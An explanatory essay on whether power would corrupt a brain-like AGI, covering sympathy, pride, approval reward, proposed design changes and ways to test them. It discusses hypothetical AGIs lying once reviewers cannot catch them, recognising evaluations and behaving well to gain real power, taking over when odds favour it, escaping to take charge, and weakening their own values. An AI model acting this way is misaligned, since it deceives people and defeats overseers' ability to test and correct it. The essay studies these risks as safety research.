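Lee also always faced people who could object. He had to win elections, keep foreign investors confident and stay on good terms with much stronger countries. The pessimist could accept all the optimist's praise of him and reply that he behaved well because of these constraints.

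Choosing examples is also a problem, because anyone who already knows how rulers turned out can pick one to support either side. A better test would take all the leaders who stayed in office for, say, twenty years, and compare how they treated powerless people early and late in their rule. Even that would leave out leaders who lost power sooner because of how they behaved, whether badly or well.

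### Why pride may need correction

The third AGI's cost of 6 stayed fixed throughout the example, but in a brain-like AGI that cost would be learned and could change. The pessimist thinks that pride has to be renewed now and then by real approval and disapproval. He points out that people start to behave in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact, as well as when they have unchecked power.

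Byrnes compares the reluctance to lie with the fear of a giant spider in a sealed box. Someone sitting on the box may know that the spider can't get out and still be anxious. Similarly, an AGI that knew nobody would discover a lie might still feel uneasy, because the situation resembled earlier ones in which somebody discovered a lie. But a person who sat on the box every day for years would probably calm down, and the AGI's unease might fade in the same way.

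Suppose the pride the third AGI would lose by lying starts at 6 and falls by 5% a year when no real person reinforces it. It drops below 5 in the fourth year, and the AGI then tells the lie. If the AGI thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, and its pride fades at the speed of its thinking, this takes about two weeks. Nobody knows the true rate, or whether the pride would fade at all. But an AGI might need correction far more often than a person would, from people who could hardly keep up with it.

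Powerful people also get worse correction from others. Byrnes says they end up surrounded by flatterers, partly because they can choose their company and flattery is pleasant, and partly because their subordinates want their approval, which makes even frank people less frank around them. Tobore adds that few people dare to challenge someone who can punish them. An AGI that ran a country's food supply would hear very little honest criticism, even if it wanted some.

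The optimist suggests finding out why people need this correction and adjusting an AGI so that it doesn't need it. The pessimist doubts this is possible, because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". The same problem affects labels for human emotions, but here the AGI is learning what is good or honest.

If the AGI keeps learning from people, it eventually learns the wrong lessons. Suppose people review its statements, and ten of them are lies. While the AGI is weak, the reviewers catch nine of the ten, and it learns that lying is bad. Once it is much more persuasive, they catch only one. They praise the other nine as honest, so the AGI now gets far more reward than punishment for lying. Pride was supposed to keep it honest when nobody could detect a lie, but if people's feedback still shapes that pride, its honesty depends on their ability to detect lies. As with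 the emotion labels, new technology could also cause the AGI to learn the wrong lessons without any deception.

If the learning stops, the AGI keeps its old reactions while its understanding of the world continues to change. It may have learned in the laboratory to feel bad about telling a technician something false. If it later controls what a whole city reads, it can give people a completely wrong picture of a new reservoir by choosing which true reports they see. The old reaction may not trigger because the AGI never says anything false. It could still be proud of being honest, though no longer in the sense its teachers intended.

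Byrnes connects this to a wider dilemma about values. If designers don't fix any of an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But fixing them rules out moral progress and makes the AGI brittle when its circumstances change.

He used to reject every plan because of one side or the other, but now thinks that was a mistake, since human societies face both dilemmas whether or not anyone builds an AGI. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continued learning and leaving values open, as people do now. He hopes to postpone the worst of the problem by having an early AGI think about it and advise people before anyone uses the AGI to transform the world. This would only partly help, because he thinks philosophical reasoning alone could severely change the AGI's concepts.

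The comparison with human societies is less reassuring than it sounds. People keep learning from others who are about as clever as they are and who can often tell when someone is lying. Several AGIs of similar ability could do this for one another, but that would protect people only if each AGI cared whether the others lied to people. On Hume's view, they might develop strict rules of honesty among themselves and see no reason to be honest with anyone weaker.

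Byrnes also expects an AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. If it cares about honesty now, it can predict that years of flattery will weaken that concern, and take precautions. It might ask people to test it in ways it can't influence, just as someone about to become famous might ask an old friend to tell him when he is being insufferable. It would have to arrange the tests while it was still honest and people could still catch it lying, because later it might not want to be tested, and people might not notice if it cheated.

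## Which causes could be designed out

An AGI that foresaw that power would corrupt it could ask people to test it, but it would be better to build one that power didn't corrupt. This looks partly feasible on Byrnes's account, because programmers can remove or change the parts of an AGI's reward function that respond to power. The table lists a possible change for each proposed cause and what that change might spoil.

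| Cause | Trigger | Machinery | Possible change | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of ruling | Power over others | A drive to dominate or to feel feared | Leave the drive out | The AGI may misread people who have it |
| Entitlement | Being able to help or harm people more | Anger that tracks strength | Leave it out, or fix the treatment the AGI expects | The AGI may notice less how people regard it |
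| Less need of people | Independence | A friend value and arousal that follow usefulness | Keep the friend value positive and arousal constant | The AGI may want everyone's approval |
| Scarce attention | Too many people, or more rewarding work | Attention that follows reward | Reward attending to people | The AGI may attend mostly to happy people |
| Objectification | A goal that people can serve | A person-detection flag that stays off | Widen what turns the flag on | The AGI may care about dolls or simulations |
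| Weaker inhibition | Safety and success | Sensitivity to punishment that falls with power | Keep the sensitivity fixed | Little, but large gains still tempt the AGI |
| Nobody can object | No chance of discovery | Shame that depends on discovery | Choose whose approval counts, and cultivate pride | The AGI may flatter its chosen judges |

Nobody has tried these changes, because no brain-like AGI exists. They suit the AGI with selected drives. In an emulation, they would require editing a particular person's brain.

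### Leaving out domination and spite

The drive to feel feared may be the easiest to design out. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists it with play, loneliness and love among many social drives that Byrnes thinks have their own brain circuits. He sees basically no use for any of these in making an AGI safe. If the circuit is separate, programmers can leave it out. The AGI could still learn to like being in control, and it would still have reasons to want power as a means to its goals.

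Spite shares a circuit with sympathy, so Byrnes suggests making the friend-or-enemy parameter always positive. The AGI could then never enjoy anyone's suffering. Byrnes thinks that sympathy for a bully's victims, plus some practical reasoning, would still be enough to make it stop the bully.

A positive friend value can still be tiny. This change would allow the drop from 0.8 to 0.2 in the earlier example, when the AGI stopped needing the technician. The designers would also have to set a minimum, and the minimum would affect Approval Reward, which uses the same parameter. An AGI with a friend value of 0.8 for everyone could want a blackmailer's approval as much as his victim's.

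Designers could avoid this by using two parameters, so that the AGI sympathised with everyone but wanted approval from only some people. But Byrnes thinks human brains don't work that way, so we could learn less from human experience about how such an AGI would turn out. He has made a similar point about every departure from the human pattern. If an AGI were like people in all respects, we could predict its conduct by looking at people, but once it differs from them, its designers need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral feeling, and nobody understands that yet. He has also suggested that the sense of fairness might come from the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case an AGI without jealousy might not care whether people shared things fairly.

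The sympathy circuit may need spite to work. It recognises another person's feeling by briefly producing a similar one, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. If it saw a man smiling at the fire in his rival's shop, it might mistake his spite for ordinary happiness and be glad for him. Byrnes thinks AGIs might therefore need some spite, at a very low level or only during training.

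Even a weak motive such as spite can determine what a powerful AGI does when nothing else is at stake. If the AGI felt spite only during training, the desires it learned from spite should fade afterwards, but its ability to recognise spite in others might also go out of date. Programmers could instead find and label the AGI's concept of spite, but then they would face the dilemma of whether to keep updating the labels.

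### Caring about people the AGI doesn't need

Designers could stop sympathy from fading as people become less useful by making arousal the same for everyone. If the friend value also stayed the same, the technician's misery would count for as much after the AGI had its own power station as it did before.

In humans, though, variable arousal keeps people from being overwhelmed by the grief of every stranger they hear about. An AGI that responded to everyone at full strength would have the motive to look away from everyone, because sympathy itself creates that motive. Arousal also scales Approval Reward, so unless the designers separated the two again, a passer-by's opinion would matter to the AGI as much as its supervisor's.

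Byrnes would add a reward for attending to people, which might counteract the motive to look away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technician's misery gives the AGI a punishment of 3.2 and that looking away gives it nothing. A reward of 1 for attending to her would still leave it 2.2 worse off than looking away, but a reward of 4 would leave it 0.8 better off, so it would keep looking. However, attending to a cheerful colleague would give it the same 4 plus 1.6 from sharing his good mood. If the AGI can easily cheer the technician up, she will soon be just as pleasant to attend to. If it can't, it will spend its time with the colleague and neglect the people whose misery is hardest to relieve.

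Designers could reward the AGI for checking on people it hadn't thought about recently. That would spread its attention more evenly, but it would also reward constant surveillance, and the AGI might satisfy the drive with recordings of people instead.

If an AGI knew most people only as entries in a database, it would help if its person detectors responded to names and medical records as well as to faces and voices. Byrnes's instinct is to tune the detectors to people and not to animals, although he thinks the human ones also respond to charismatic animals. Animals would then depend on people wanting the AGI to treat them well, which he says people mostly do when it requires no sacrifice. This would do little to protect chickens if treating them better raised the price of eggs.

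If the detectors are too broad, a capable AGI could find easy ways to satisfy its sympathy. Suppose simulated people turn on the flag and one data centre can run a million of them, all seemingly delighted. The AGI might then get more reward from the data centre than from a town that needed the same electricity. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the simulations feel anything, which the detectors can't determine.

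### How much sympathy is too much

Most of these changes make sympathy harder to switch off, but strong sympathy has dangers too. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person into an experience machine, which supplies pleasant illusions, or to slip an antidepressant into his drink. He cites lobotomies as a historical example. Sympathy can also lead us to give others what we would enjoy ourselves, as when a sociable aunt throws a surprise party for a shy nephew. Approval Reward usually holds people back, since they don't want to be someone who drugs a friend.

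Byrnes's optimist argues that sympathy must have a suitable strength. Extremely strong sympathy would make the AGI force bliss on everyone, and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence the AGI without overwhelming its other motives. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows what that strength is.

The right setting for sympathy might also disappear as the AGI became more capable. Suppose its sympathy has strength s, and repairing a stranger's heating gives it a reward of 2s but takes effort worth 3. It then does the repair only if s is above 1.5. Secretly drugging a grieving widow to make her feel better gives it 4s but brings a loss of 10 from pride and expected disapproval, so it leaves her alone if s is below 2.5. Any value between 1.5 and 2.5 works. If the AGI then invents a better drug that would give it 10s, it leaves her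 alone only if s is below 1, which is too weak for it to repair the heating. A suitable setting would remain only if the AGI minded the drugging more as the drug became more powerful, or found repairs easier.

Byrnes acknowledges that an AGI could undo its designers' decisions by modifying itself or building successors. He thinks his plans would be stable in this respect if they worked at all, but says he didn't think about it too carefully. One reason to agree with him is that an AGI that cares about people can foresee that they would suffer if it stopped caring, which gives it a reason not to stop. But it could weaken its sympathy for what seemed like a kind reason. Surgeons learn some detachment because trembling hands don't help the patient, and an AGI responsible for millions of sick people might conclude that it would serve them better if their pain bothered it less. It might then misjudge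 how much sympathy it could lose and still want to serve them.

### Sensitivity to punishment and risk

The simplest change in the table is to keep the AGI's sensitivity to punishment from falling as it gains power. Programmers mainly have to avoid copying whatever links power to that sensitivity in the brain.

A reader of Byrnes's essay proposes a more ambitious adjustment, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Developers would make AGIs so risk-averse that they would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. For example, an AGI might value an amount x of resources at 1 − e^(−x), which never rises above 1. A guaranteed payment of 2 is then worth about 0.86. Taking over is worth nearly 1 if it succeeds and, we can assume, nothing if it fails. With an 80% chance of success, the attempt is worth about 0.8, so the AGI accepts the payment.

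Byrnes objects that an AGI willing to risk a later catastrophe for a payment today would also give people bad advice that they liked, if that got it paid. The scheme also becomes less effective as the AGI becomes more powerful. With a 90% chance of success, taking over is worth 0.9, more than the payment. Risk aversion restrains the AGI only while people have a reasonable chance of defeating it, so it doesn't help when nobody can object.

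### Two routes to pride in honesty

Pride might still restrain an AGI that had no reason to fear anyone, if designers could make it proud of the right things. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs. He enjoys their approval when he talks about wine, and later he enjoys just imagining their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine from the start. When he meets another enthusiast, his excitement about wine leads him to admire that person. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the sort of person his new heroes would admire.

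Byrnes thinks the desire-first route may also work through what he calls "internal cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. He used to attribute this effect to a mistaken assumption that other people share one's tastes. A very intelligent AGI would soon correct such a mistake, but cross-talk that doesn't depend on a false belief could last.

On the person-first route, programmers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval an AGI cares about, a choice parents don't have with their teenagers. Suppose the programmers choose a thoughtful man called Hugh. They still couldn't choose what the AGI learns from his approval. If Hugh approves of 100 things the AGI does, perhaps 80 of them involve honesty, but all 100 involve Hugh looking pleased, so the AGI would probably learn to please Hugh. Byrnes expects it to end up with an ordinary desire for status, and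 to be happy to lie and cheat for approval.

Designers might try to stop the AGI's learning after it has earned approval honestly but before it discovers flattery. Byrnes doubts such a point would exist, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Hugh reacts immediately to how the AGI comes across, while a lie may have no visible effect for years.

Research on people gives another reason not to rely on a desire for approval. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues compared people in high-power roles with people in high-status roles. In studies with 824 participants, those with power were more likely to help someone or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. An AGI that strongly desired admiration might similarly hesitate to help someone when helping would be unpopular. But the studies compared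 power with status, so they don't show that power made anyone kinder than they would have been with neither.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He would make the AGI dislike being confused and delight in understanding things, and he hopes it would come to take pride in being honest and clear with people. Any capable AGI will want to avoid confusion, since confusion gets in the way of its goals. But it could want to understand things and still deceive others, as a chess player can love understanding the position and still hide a trap from his opponent. Pride is meant to make the AGI want other people to understand things too.

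This route is especially promising for an AGI that no longer needs anyone, because the pleasure of understanding doesn't depend on human help or approval and so would keep renewing part of the AGI's pride. But its pride in being honest with others would still depend on whom it admires. If it came to admire only other AGIs, it might be scrupulously honest with them and careless about what it told people.

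Byrnes's main evidence is his own temperament. He explains his scruples about honesty this way, and thinks many people doing good work on AGI safety are similar. He admits he may like the plan partly because it is familiar. His pessimist finds it terrifyingly convoluted and doubts it would survive new technology and great power. His optimist replies that it may look convoluted only because nobody has found the general principle behind it.

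Even under this plan, Byrnes would want the AGI to care somewhat about real people's approval, because it needs someone to share its discoveries with. He thinks the wish for approval brings some respect for democratic fairness as well as a temptation to flatter. A love of truth wouldn't supply that respect by itself, since an AGI could honestly tell the villagers that it was about to flood their valley and still flood it.

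### Power as responsibility

Some psychologists think power can increase concern for others. Tost and Johnson (2019) argue in *The prosocial side of power* that people with power over others in teams and organisations often feel responsible for them, both because managers are expected to use power kindly and because they know their subordinates depend on them. They argue that this feeling produces solidarity, which leads managers to put their subordinates' interests ahead of their own. They tested these ideas in a survey and three preregistered experiments.

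Kai Sassenberg, Annika Scholl and their colleagues have studied why only some powerholders behave this way. They distinguish seeing power as an opportunity to "make things happen" from seeing it as a responsibility to "take care of things". *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, participants divided tokens with another person. Those who read that they had the "opportunity and freedom" to make the division kept more for themselves than those who read that it was their "task and responsibility". In another, the recipient could reject the offer, but powerful participants would still receive 90% of what they had allotted themselves. Even so, those whom the researchers had led to think about responsibility were fairer.

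A sense of responsibility also makes people more willing to take advice, according to *Whether power holders construe their power as responsibility or opportunity*, by de Wit, Scheepers and colleagues. In one of their studies, professionals from Chile and the Netherlands estimated things like the price of an expensive holiday, then saw an expert's estimate and could revise their own. Those who had just written about feeling responsible for less powerful people took more of the advice than those who had written about power as an opportunity. A comparison group of leaders, who had written about their last working day, behaved like the opportunity group. Powerful people may therefore see their position as an opportunity by default, at least in mostly Western samples.

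These experiments are brief, and some used fairly small samples. Telling people that dividing tokens is a responsibility also hints that they should be fair. Scholl and colleagues say it isn't clear whether responsibility causes all of these effects or some come from a goal of helping others. The findings suggest that how powerholders understand their role can change what they do, but they don't show that this effect would persist after twenty years of absolute power.

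The obvious design is to tell an AGI that its power is a responsibility. In people, that message probably works by appealing to guilt, pride or sympathy, so an AGI without such drives would understand it but have no reason to act on it. An AGI with selected drives might take pride in looking after people, but its circumstances would often work against this. In two studies, participants felt more responsible for a subordinate they expected to meet in person than for one they expected to work with digitally, and most of an AGI's contact with people would be digital. Leaders who felt more powerful also felt more responsible if they identified strongly with their organisation, but less responsible if they identified weakly with it. An AGI might not see itself as part of the same group as people.

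Tost and Johnson's emphasis on dependence suggests that designers could replace arousal in the sympathy circuit with a measure of how much the other person depends on the AGI. Sympathy would then grow as the AGI became more powerful.

Suppose the technician's friend value is 0.8, and the multiplier for dependence is 1 when she could manage without the AGI and 3 when she couldn't. If she is miserable (−4), her dependence raises the AGI's punishment from 3.2 to 9.6. But if she is happy (+2), it also raises the reward, from 1.6 to 4.8. The AGI would get three times as much pleasure from her happiness when she needs its help, which gives it a reason to keep her dependent. Applying the larger multiplier only to suffering would remove that reason, but it would also strengthen the motive to look away.

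Responsibility also has drawbacks in people. Scholl and colleagues found that powerful people who saw their role as a responsibility had heart and circulation responses closer to those of people under threat, and they warn that such people may deliberate too long. An AGI needn't have anything like stress, and it could deliberate quickly. A bigger concern is that it could take care of people without letting them decide. Willingness to take advice may help, but only if the AGI thinks the advice is worth having.

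### Testing with pretended power

Suppose designers build an AGI with all these changes and want to know whether power will corrupt it. If they give it power over a real country and power corrupts it, they may be unable to take the power back. So they might put it in charge of a simulated country and tell it the country is real.

The AGI's behavior in a test with pretend power could mislead the testers in either direction. If it saw through the pretence, a ruthless AGI might behave well to get real power later, while a kind one might cut off the heating because it knew nobody would be cold. The result would mean more if the AGI was convinced, but a short test still couldn't show how it would change over many years. Even a sincere promise would prove little, because the AGI, like Yudkowsky's honest revolutionary, might not know how power would change it.

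In *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, Tost (2015) distinguishes the power that comes with someone's position from the psychological experience of power. A convincing simulation might give an AGI the experience of power without the position. If the AGI's conduct depended on its actual position, for example because it no longer needed people, the simulation would not reproduce the cause.

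Tests of current language models are already hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The news site Transformer reported that, in its written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It may recognise tests even more often than this suggests, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. These models aren't brain-like, but recognising a test takes knowledge rather than any particular motive, so a more capable AGI of any kind should be better at it.

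Designers could test some of the causes without faking the situation. If robots took over the technician's job, the AGI would no longer need her. Its programmers wrote the reward function, so they could record the friend value, the arousal and the punishment it felt when she was miserable, and see whether these fell over the following months. The AGI could influence these signals by choosing what to think about, but faking them would be harder than faking good behaviour. Steady signals would be good evidence that the AGI's sympathy for her didn't depend on her usefulness, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a population that couldn't switch it off.

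### Withholding the power

Seth Herd co-wrote a paper on how human social instincts could help make brain-like AGI safe, but he no longer thinks that approach is adequate. He doubts anyone will manage to copy those instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He also argues that copying them wouldn't be enough, because people behave well only within a particular social setting, and an AGI wouldn't be in it.

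His examples are slavery and genocide. Psychopaths may help start these atrocities, but the atrocities also require many people with normal social instincts. Some persuade themselves that the victims started the conflict or aren't really human, which lets them feel good about themselves and avoid clashing with their peers. Others know this is false but go along because their families would suffer if they refused.

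A reply to Herd points out that a language model has no peer group to pressure it. A brain-like AGI might not have one either, unless it worked among copies of itself, and it would have no family to protect. But peers also stop people from doing wrong, so an AGI without peers would lack that restraint. The main reason to expect a kind AGI to stay kind is that many people with human social drives are kind. Herd's examples weaken that reason, because those people live among others who can challenge them, but the examples don't establish that a kind AGI would turn cruel.

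If changes to the AGI can't be trusted, people could refuse to give it much power. Byrnes's favourite plan partly does this. The AGI could read every book and website but not alter anything. It would discuss with people how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, and they would decide what to do. Byrnes chose the plan because it might be achievable. He says he hates it and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

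An adviser can still become powerful. In Emerson's terms, it has power over people who depend on its advice, and an extremely persuasive AGI may not need any other kind of control. Byrnes also sees a problem with how much the AGI should care about the future. If it cares too much, it will try to escape and take charge, and if it cares too little, its advice won't focus on what matters. He thinks some people strike a suitable balance, so an AGI might too.

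One developer's restraint also wouldn't bind the others. Byrnes assumes that once one group has built a brain-like AGI, many others will within a year or two, perhaps within months. A company whose AGI only gives advice would then compete with companies whose AGIs run factories and trade on their own account. The cautious company would be under pressure to give its AGI more power, whether or not anyone knew how power would affect it.
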